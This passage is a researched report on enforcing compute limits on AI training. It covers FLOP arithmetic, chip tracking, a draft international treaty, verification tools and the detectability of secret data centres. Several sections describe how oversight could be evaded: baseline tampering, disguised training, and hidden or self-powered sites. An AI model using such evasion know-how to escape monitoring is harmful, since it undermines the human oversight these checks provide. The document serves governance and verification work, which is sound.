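# Which controls on dangerous AI development can be enforced, and how early they must begin

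## What makes a limit on AI development enforceable?

Limits on AI development are rules about which AI systems a company or state may build, and on what conditions. Most limits in force or under discussion are based on how much computation a developer uses to build a system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes two examples. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs until it was revoked in January 2025. Proposed treaties would go further and forbid training above a set amount of computation.

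Whether anyone can enforce a limit on AI development depends mostly on how much hardware the forbidden project needs. A developer who needs tens of thousands of specialised chips has to buy them from a handful of suppliers, house them in an industrial building and find a power company willing to deliver megawatts, while one who needs only two servers can put them in a back room. The limit may fail to stop the smaller developer, either because the project breaks it without leaving anything for an inspector to find or because the project uses too little computation to be illegal. The legality of small projects is partly deliberate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard work on the subject, recommends exempting small-scale computing, largely to protect privacy.

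The same AI system can be on different sides of this divide at different times. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Running it afterwards takes only a few.

### Training, inference and the units

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. Training is the computation that produces the weights. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then adapts or strengthens the model. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), reinforcement learning at this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs.

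A rule that counts only the computation used in training misses inference, the computation a model uses to answer. This matters because longer inference can improve a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

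Analysts measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Because sites use different chips, analysts convert each site's hardware into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

A cap on the compute used in a single training run is much looser than a cap on a whole project's compute. "Training compute" usually means the FLOP used in the run that produced the released model, including post-training but not earlier experiments. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more compute in total, including experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

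### Which inputs a government could control

Developers combine chips, data, algorithms and skilled people to produce a file of weights. In principle, a government could try to control any of these. Sastry and colleagues rated each on how easily an authority could see, count and withhold it, and on how few suppliers it comes from, because having few suppliers makes it traceable.

| | Seen | Counted | Withheld | Traced to few suppliers |
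|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (compute) | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Finished weights | Low | Low | Medium | High |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons for them are fairly solid. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can easily make another. Sastry and colleagues point to the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. People are harder to copy, but civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to them, and there is no good way to measure who could build a frontier system. Barnett is a little more hopeful, because so few researchers can still advance the frontier that a government would have trouble hiding their disappearance if it recruited the best of them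 into a secret programme. This would help expose a programme that relied on well-known researchers, but not one in which AI systems did the research.

The "medium" rating for withholding finished weights seems too generous. A company can keep its weights private until someone steals or publishes them, and after that nobody can get every copy back. Barnett puts the top open-weight models, which anyone may download, at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. A state that deleted a dangerous model in good faith might be unable to prove to a rival that no copy survived.

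That leaves the chips, and Sastry and colleagues' case for governing AI through compute rests on four properties.

Compute is detectable because a large training cluster needs high-speed networking, cooling and a power supply that takes permits and negotiation to get. The building can cover several football fields. A state could hide a cluster underground or inside another factory, at extra cost. The bigger problem for enforcement is that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing.

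Computing power is excludable because chips are physical objects, and whoever has a chip can cut off anyone else's access to it. It is also rivalrous, because while one user is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could refuse to serve them.

Compute is quantifiable because chips can be counted and have specifications (operations per second, memory, bandwidth between chips). Training runs are harder to quantify than hardware. Ansari notes that the EU and US rules both relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

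The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) attributes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This concentration makes new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, but it could change if more firms learned to make them.

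The UN board lists another property before these, that compute is *necessary*, and the whole approach depends on it. If a dangerous system no longer needed many chips, the other properties could stop mattering even if chips still had them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale uses of compute could pose major risks and probably call for other approaches.

### From a controllable input to enforcement

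A limit on AI development is enforceable only if governments can control an input to that development, violations leave a trace, someone notices them in time, and a response can stop them. Sastry and colleagues point out that legal penalties are possible only if the legal system knows that a violation occurred. With AI, the timing is unusually strict. Fining a polluting factory after the fact at least stops the pollution, but a finished training run produces a file that fits on a portable drive, and closing the data centre a week later does not remove it. The authorities therefore have to notice, decide and act during the run or, better, before it begins.

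An authority must also be able to act against the violator. It can act against a large cluster by cutting the power, having the cloud provider close the account or blocking the next shipment of chips. None of these options is available against someone who already owns a few machines and whose location is unknown.

Sastry and colleagues think that waiting to regulate the use of AI systems, as governments do with most products, would be inadequate alone for the most severe risks, though they expect any regime to include rules on use. Single copies of a model run on so little hardware that, in their view, finding them all is extremely difficult. A service with millions of customers needs thousands of chips and is visible, but a dangerous use may need only one copy.

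### From FLOP to chips, days and megawatts

How much trace a project leaves, and for how long, follows from simple arithmetic. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips spend part of any run waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40% utilisation is a reasonable working figure. Each chip then contributes 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

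Sastry and colleagues put the full power rating of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. At that rating, sixteen chips (two servers) draw about 20 kW, less than twenty American homes use. Ten thousand chips draw about 13 MW, not counting cooling.

| Hardware | Power | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 20 kW | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
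| 10,000 H100s | about 10 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | 1 month | 9–10 months |
| 100,000 H100s | about 100 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

These figures are accurate to within a factor of two or three. The number format alone can account for a factor of two, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, like the Epoch AI database it draws on, counts each operation as one FLOP whatever the format. Very large clusters may also fall short of 40%.

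Chips and time are interchangeable in the formula, though in practice only up to a point. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. But a secret project that spent five years on a 10^24 FLOP run would finish with five-year-old methods.

Larger data centres make violations easier to see but leave less time to stop them. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 GW and cost $35 billion, so nobody could hide it. If one run could use the whole site at 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days, and an inspector who visited once a month could miss it entirely.

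### How large frontier training runs are now

The highest published estimate of training compute is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. By the formula above, that is 100,000 H100s for nine months, or 300,000 for three. An Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips and likely more. According to leaked data cited in the same article, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 25,000 older A100 chips and 90 to 100 days. At a third of an H100's speed per chip, that is a bit under 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The GPT-6 Astra estimate is more than thirty times that. Hardware on this scale also exists outside the leading developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's labs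 and Meta's together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The largest known training run is only the largest that outsiders have managed to estimate. Developers usually keep the size of their runs secret, and Epoch AI's database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took clearly less, he said, and the models below that level included ones that had advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models, and said that Anthropic had been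 recommending 10^25 since June. A lower threshold would cover more models that the public knows little about, because public information quickly becomes less complete below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the number of published models at 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its own projections.

The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, and noted that the company's figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. He guessed that Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that about 10^26 would be enough to match it using methods that became available in 2026. These are an outsider's guesses, but his reading of "most" is right, and the disclosure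 does not show that the strongest models can be trained with little compute.

Two servers in a back room can perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in three months. Before they could train a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP in that time, the computing power needed would have to fall by a factor of 2,000. For a model that now takes 10^25 FLOP, it would have to fall by a factor of 200. How long that margin lasts depends on how fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls.

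## How can limits on large training runs be checked?

The most detailed public plan for checking a limit on AI training is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty without having to trust each other, so much of the text is about verification, which means checking that the other parties keep to the rules.

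Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. But they give figures for nearly everything, so readers can work out what a verified limit would involve.

### The limits in the draft treaty

The treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission, and smaller runs would need none. A separate rule would cover models that exist before the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody could stop people from running those models, but the treaty would ban training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

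Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared, monitored site. Chips would count as a group if they were in the same place, shared a fast network or worked on a job together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. It is meant to make illegal training runs impractically slow on unmonitored hardware.

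| Limit | What it applies to | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | New training: permission needed above this | 7 to 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of older models: banned above this | 10 weeks to 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | New training: banned above this | 2 to 5 years |

The shorter times assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. The longer times assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

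The ban on new training looks fairly safe against someone with 16 chips, because their model would be years out of date by the time it was finished. The limit on further training looks much weaker, because a group with a strong open-weight model and no more than the legal number of unmonitored chips could exceed it within months.

Before a run that needs permission, the developer would submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, since a new technique could make a small run as powerful as a large one. During the run, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. This is a lot to ask of a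 company, even though the inspectors could not take any data away. The technical body could also grant exemptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars, including for runs above 10^24 FLOP.

### Where to set the threshold

Other proposals set the limit higher, at 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) or 10^27 (Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre). A limit of 10^27 would have allowed every model with a published estimate of its training compute, including GPT-6 Astra, while 10^24 would have stopped even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24.

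Higher limits are much easier to police, because a project needs more chips to break them. The table below shows how many H100s it would take to reach each limit in two years, again with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. The last column is based on Scher and colleagues' views on how hard it is to find sites of different sizes.

| Proposal | Limit | H100s needed to reach it in two years | Finding a site of that size |
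|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 | Very hard |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 160 | Hard or uncertain |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 | Probably easy |

If the limit were 10^27 operations, inspectors could ignore most projects with fewer than about 16,000 chips, which would spare nearly every university and small company. Lowering the limit to 10^24 would mean they also had to consider projects with as few as two servers.

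The argument for a low limit is that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better methods keep raising what a model of any given size can do. Scher and colleagues therefore set the ban slightly below the level of models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a buffer. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have, since it made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which also counts against the higher figures. A limit of 10^27 FLOP might slow the largest projects, but it would leave developers a lot of room to improve on today's best models.

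Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. Any fixed threshold will go out of date, so the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

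### Tracking chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies and factories can make them. TSMC dominates the production of processors, and ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Most AI chips also come from one family of TSMC production processes, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that fewer than 20 factories make the processors for leading AI chips. They thought that tracking critical equipment such as lithography machines could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

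Under the treaty, monitoring would start where firms make the processors and the memory. It would continue through packaging, which joins the two into one unit, and then through testing and assembly into servers. At each handover, firms would record which chips they passed on and to whom. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Monitoring both processors and memory gives inspectors a cross-check, since a manufacturer that hid some processors would still need memory for them. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

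Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring factories. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors monitor former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying the vehicles that left. AI chips are harder to monitor because the outside of a chip reveals little about what it can do. Access to the factories is also a political problem. Taiwan makes most of the chips but has an awkward diplomatic status, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one that already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. Monitors would also need access to the chip industry China is building.

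Chips already in use are harder to account for. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that there were millions of them and knew of no central register. The treaty would give each country 120 days to find every group of chips above the 16-chip limit, bring it into a declared site and submit a list. The country would then update the list at least every 90 days. To find the chips, authorities could search sales records, interview technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

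Finding hidden sites is a separate problem from checking declared ones. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth finding even if new ones will soon vastly outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Under their limits, this is clearly right. If inspectors found 99.9% of a million H100s, the remaining thousand could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about a month.

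At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today but notes that it is labour-intensive and not continuous. Cameras would partly fill the gaps between visits. Eventually, inspectors might be able to check chips' locations remotely by timing their replies to signals from servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far a chip is from each server. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method would take two to four years to develop. It would require keeping a secret code inside each chip safe from the chip's owner, and they doubted that current chips could do that against a capable state.

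### Checking what the chips compute

Counting chips does not reveal what they are being used for, since training and inference use the same basic arithmetic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that operators declare what they use their chips for. A verifier would then have to establish that the declarations are true, that the declared work is allowed, that declared sites are doing nothing else and that there are no undeclared sites. The system is about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a violator will choose the one that is easiest to evade.

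The simplest way to check a declaration is to let inspectors read the code. This needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. But inspectors would also see secrets that companies guard closely, and that governments may one day guard as they do the locations of nuclear weapons.

Inspectors could learn less and still rule out large training runs by limiting the connections between chips. In a large run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Chips that answer users' questions mostly exchange text, which takes far less capacity. An inspector could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart considered this one of the most promising methods because it uses existing equipment and needs no access to code.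 The slow connections could hinder legitimate work with images and video, and better methods of training over them could defeat the restriction. The method also suits a high limit on training compute better than a low one, because a group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about seven months but would need about six years to reach 10^25.

Another option is to measure power use or network traffic from outside. Scher and Thiergart doubted that such measurements alone could catch a determined state, which could probably disguise training if it accepted some loss of efficiency. They thought the method would work better if inspectors first read the code, confirmed that the chips were doing approved work and recorded the measurements as a baseline. After that, inspectors would only need to check that new measurements matched the baseline.

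*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a version of this idea. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip most common in AI, and fitted a detector using only recordings of permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training and permitted inference alternated on the chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

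These results are much better than Scher and Thiergart's doubts would suggest, but they come from a prototype. At the same error rate, a site with 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large training run should cause. More seriously, an operator who tampers with the baseline recording can make the detector miss training without any sign that something is wrong. Someone trustworthy would still have to confirm what the chips were doing when the recording was made.

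Verifiers can also repeat part of the declared work. The operator keeps a log of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats a short stretch of training and checks whether the result matches the log. This takes far less computing power than the original run. But it requires a computing cluster that both sides trust not to leak the model, and Baker and colleagues listed building such clusters among the tasks still to be done.

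In the longer term, chips could provide evidence of how they are used. Some already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break current versions. A separate secure processor in a tamper-proof box could do a similar job for existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record the data moving in and out of a cluster, but the design is still schematic.

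Until these tools exist, much of the evidence would have to come from people. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. It is unclear how much, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

The development times below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, except for the row on staff, which follows Baker and colleagues.

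| Method | What it can show | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Declared chips are where they should be | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Little preparation |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Chips cannot join a large run | Under 1 year |
| Power and network measurements with a baseline | Chips are still doing approved work | Under 2 years |
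| Re-running parts of declared work | Declared training really happened | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors next to chips | What the chips are doing, in detail | 2–5 years |
| Switching chips off | Chips are doing nothing | Under 1 year |

We can infer little about calendar dates from these estimates, because they count time from when someone funds the work. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips in the year or so before they wrote. Two years after the estimates, the current detector is a prototype and the network device exists only as a drawing.

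### How precise the checks must be

Verifiers will rarely be able to confirm everything a site has done, but they can add up the work they have confirmed and check whether the rest is large enough to contain an illegal run. A site with 100,000 H100s performs about 10^26 FLOP a month at 40% utilisation. To rule out a 10^24 FLOP run within that month, inspectors would have to account for 99% of the work. If the run could be spread over a year, they would have to account for 99.9% of the year's work. Even honest records can be less exact than this, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory and so do more work than the declared run needs.

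Baker and colleagues studied only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which is a serious problem for the treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit. Three thousand H100s running for three months perform about 10^25 FLOP, so checking the limit would require roughly ten times more sensitivity than their methods aim for.

Lui (2026) writes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that verifying that training stays under a FLOP limit is arguably more demanding than verifying that chips only run approved models, but it would let some training continue. Scher and colleagues' band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP depends on verifying such a limit.

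If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the treaty would require operators to switch the chips off. Inspectors could verify this fairly easily from a site's power supply and heat, but everyone who relied on those chips would lose the service. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the technical tools are not ready. This may be slightly too pessimistic, since reading code and slowing connections need no new inventions. But setting up these methods at every large site could take months, and until then switching the chips off might be the only step both sides could verify.

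### Disclosing how companies use their compute

A limit on training runs does not stop the research that makes the next run more effective. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if developers delay training but continue this research, unused improvements will pile up and could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumes. Lifland's AI forecasting organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants to slow the research too. As a first step, it proposes that each company regularly publish how it divides its compute among different kinds of work and have an outside auditor check the figures.

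*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which the company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, the log would include the code and data. It would also link each job to any AI agents that started it or that it started, so an auditor could follow work that AI systems hand to one another. For customers' use, the log would record the account, the model and the amount of text, as well as the text itself unless an agreement with the customer forbade storing it.

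AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research (work that makes models more capable), 19% for serving customers, 4% for detecting misuse and 4% for other research, while 7% sits idle. The company might publish these figures every two weeks, with an estimate of their error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had not classed as capabilities research.

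The auditor would have to check that the jobs in the log match the published shares and that the company has no other compute outside the log. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic version would work if companies were under pressure to cheat. With stronger auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it would be small enough to show whether a company had moved most of its chips from research to customers, but too large for Scher and colleagues' treaty, because 6% of a month's work at a site with 100,000 H100s is enough for six training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

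Deciding what counts as capabilities research may be harder than logging it. Dean and Larsen would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. By that definition, teaching a model to notice its own mistakes would count, since a model that catches its errors is also better at mathematics. A company whose capabilities research was capped would have a reason to call the same project safety work. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition, but argue that this matters little as long as companies cannot get large improvements out of compute in the other categories. Someone would still have to judge, project by project, which improvements are large, and many of the people best qualified to do so probably work for the companies.

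In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail. One advantage of the proposal over the treaty is that a single company could start publishing the figures without waiting for any government.

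### What current rules require

The main laws that refer to training compute use it to decide which developers have extra duties, and do not cap it. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can demand information, examine the model and restrict its sale in Europe. These are real enforcement powers, but they cover only models on the European market, and the Act includes no system for counting chips or checking what they compute.

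California's SB 53 has a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP. Large developers that train a model above it must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below the threshold. This law, too, doesn't limit how large a model a developer may train.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the state had passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Paying for independent checks is already a problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, and Stan reported that OpenAI had paid for it.

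The closest thing the United States has to a national audit requirement is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, under an accord they had signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. If those standards gave auditors access to chip inventories and complete job logs, the accord could produce something close to the disclosures that the AI Futures Project wants. The companies would still need to agree on a limit before auditors could check compliance.

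## How small or scattered can secret training be and still be found?

Inspectors can only check data centres they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) try to estimate how small a secret data centre must be to escape detection. They start from the principle that any hardware that could be used to break an agreement must be under some form of control. Authorities must therefore stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that someone has hidden.

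For each enforcement task, Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the *enforcement breaking point*, the size of violation below which a measure stops working. The eight proposals they compared focus most on chips that are already monitored. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need less hardware.

Monitoring known chips gets more expensive as the forbidden projects shrink, because more people could carry one out. It still works, because inspectors watch every chip at a declared site regardless of a project's size and can have the power cut as a fallback.

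Tracking new chips also remains effective while so few factories can make them. If a violation needed very little computing power, a crude secret factory might eventually supply the chips, but it would be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used them.

Smaller hidden sites are harder to find because they give off weaker signals and resemble more of the buildings around them. If governments tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

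### From 100,000 chips to 100

The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings for sites that nobody is trying to hide. The last column applies the formula from the first section, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation for the lower figures, and 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation for the higher ones.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Satellites | Aircraft and drones | Electricity records | Possible training in a year |
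|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work | Work | Work | 1.3–3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Work | Work | Work partly | 1.3–3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Fail | Work partly | Work partly | 1.3–3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1.3–3 × 10^24 FLOP |

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to miss. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts recognise large AI data centres by their outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. Backup generators usually need an air quality permit, which often lists their number and size. When news reports mentioned Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts found freshly cleared land in satellite images of the county and matched the new buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

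A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. These are unusual on a building that small. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Electricity records are less helpful for finding such a site. A power company would certainly notice a steady load of 10 MW, but the world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size or larger, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw power around the clock.

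A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres draw at least as much power as such a site. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings. Millions of American businesses have similar electrical loads.

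There is no clear size below which human sources and documents stop being useful for finding secret training. Smaller sites employ fewer people and need fewer permits, so they leave fewer witnesses and records. One technician who talks can expose a site of any size, but no authority can count on that happening.

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights at one small data centre in August 2026. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) expected the main run to take about three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) put the hardware at eleven Nvidia GB200 systems, which hold 72 chips each, and the planned computation at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware is equivalent to roughly 1,800 H100s and draws perhaps 1.5 MW. At the planned pace, a site too small for satellites to pick out could exceed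 the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP ban in a little over a month.

### How solid the 10,000 figure is

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them. If someone does, they think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape detection, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. An operator can weaken most outward signs at some cost, and a site that generates its own electricity doesn't appear in a power company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten say this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

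The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends heavily on one open-source experiment. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that. But those four drew only 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW. Satellite detection could therefore start to fail closer to 3,000 H100-equivalents than 10,000.

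The smallest detectable size could also be higher for some data centre designs. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Thermal images might help with such buildings. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image that revealed activity inside a Texas bitcoin mine. But the mine is one of the largest data centres in the United States, so the image is little evidence that the method would work on small sites.

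Better chips also make secret training easier to hide, because cooling equipment indicates how much power a site uses, not how much it computes. A server with H100s needs about 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI estimated in late 2026 that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, gets the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s from 946 MW, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. A 10 MW site would hold about 8,000 H100s, or newer chips equivalent to nearly 12,000 H100s.

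Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is best read as what a competent search with public tools can find. Intelligence agencies may do much better because they can combine satellite images with informants, intercepted messages and purchase records, but outsiders don't know how well that works.

*Is a pause enforceable?*, the paper's own short summary, says a pause on AI development seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But even if that figure is right, a developer who is willing to wait needs fewer chips. In a year, 10,000 H100s could perform more computation than Anthropic says it used for most of its 2026 Claude models. A secret project with methods as good as Anthropic's could probably train a similar model at a site of that size, which is near the limit of what satellites can find. The same site would need three to seven years to match the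 computation estimated for GPT-6 Astra. A site with 100,000 chips would need only four to nine months, but it would be much harder to hide.

Of the limits that have been proposed, then, only 10^27 FLOP is comfortably beyond a single hidden site of 10,000.

### How much of the world's hardware is accounted for

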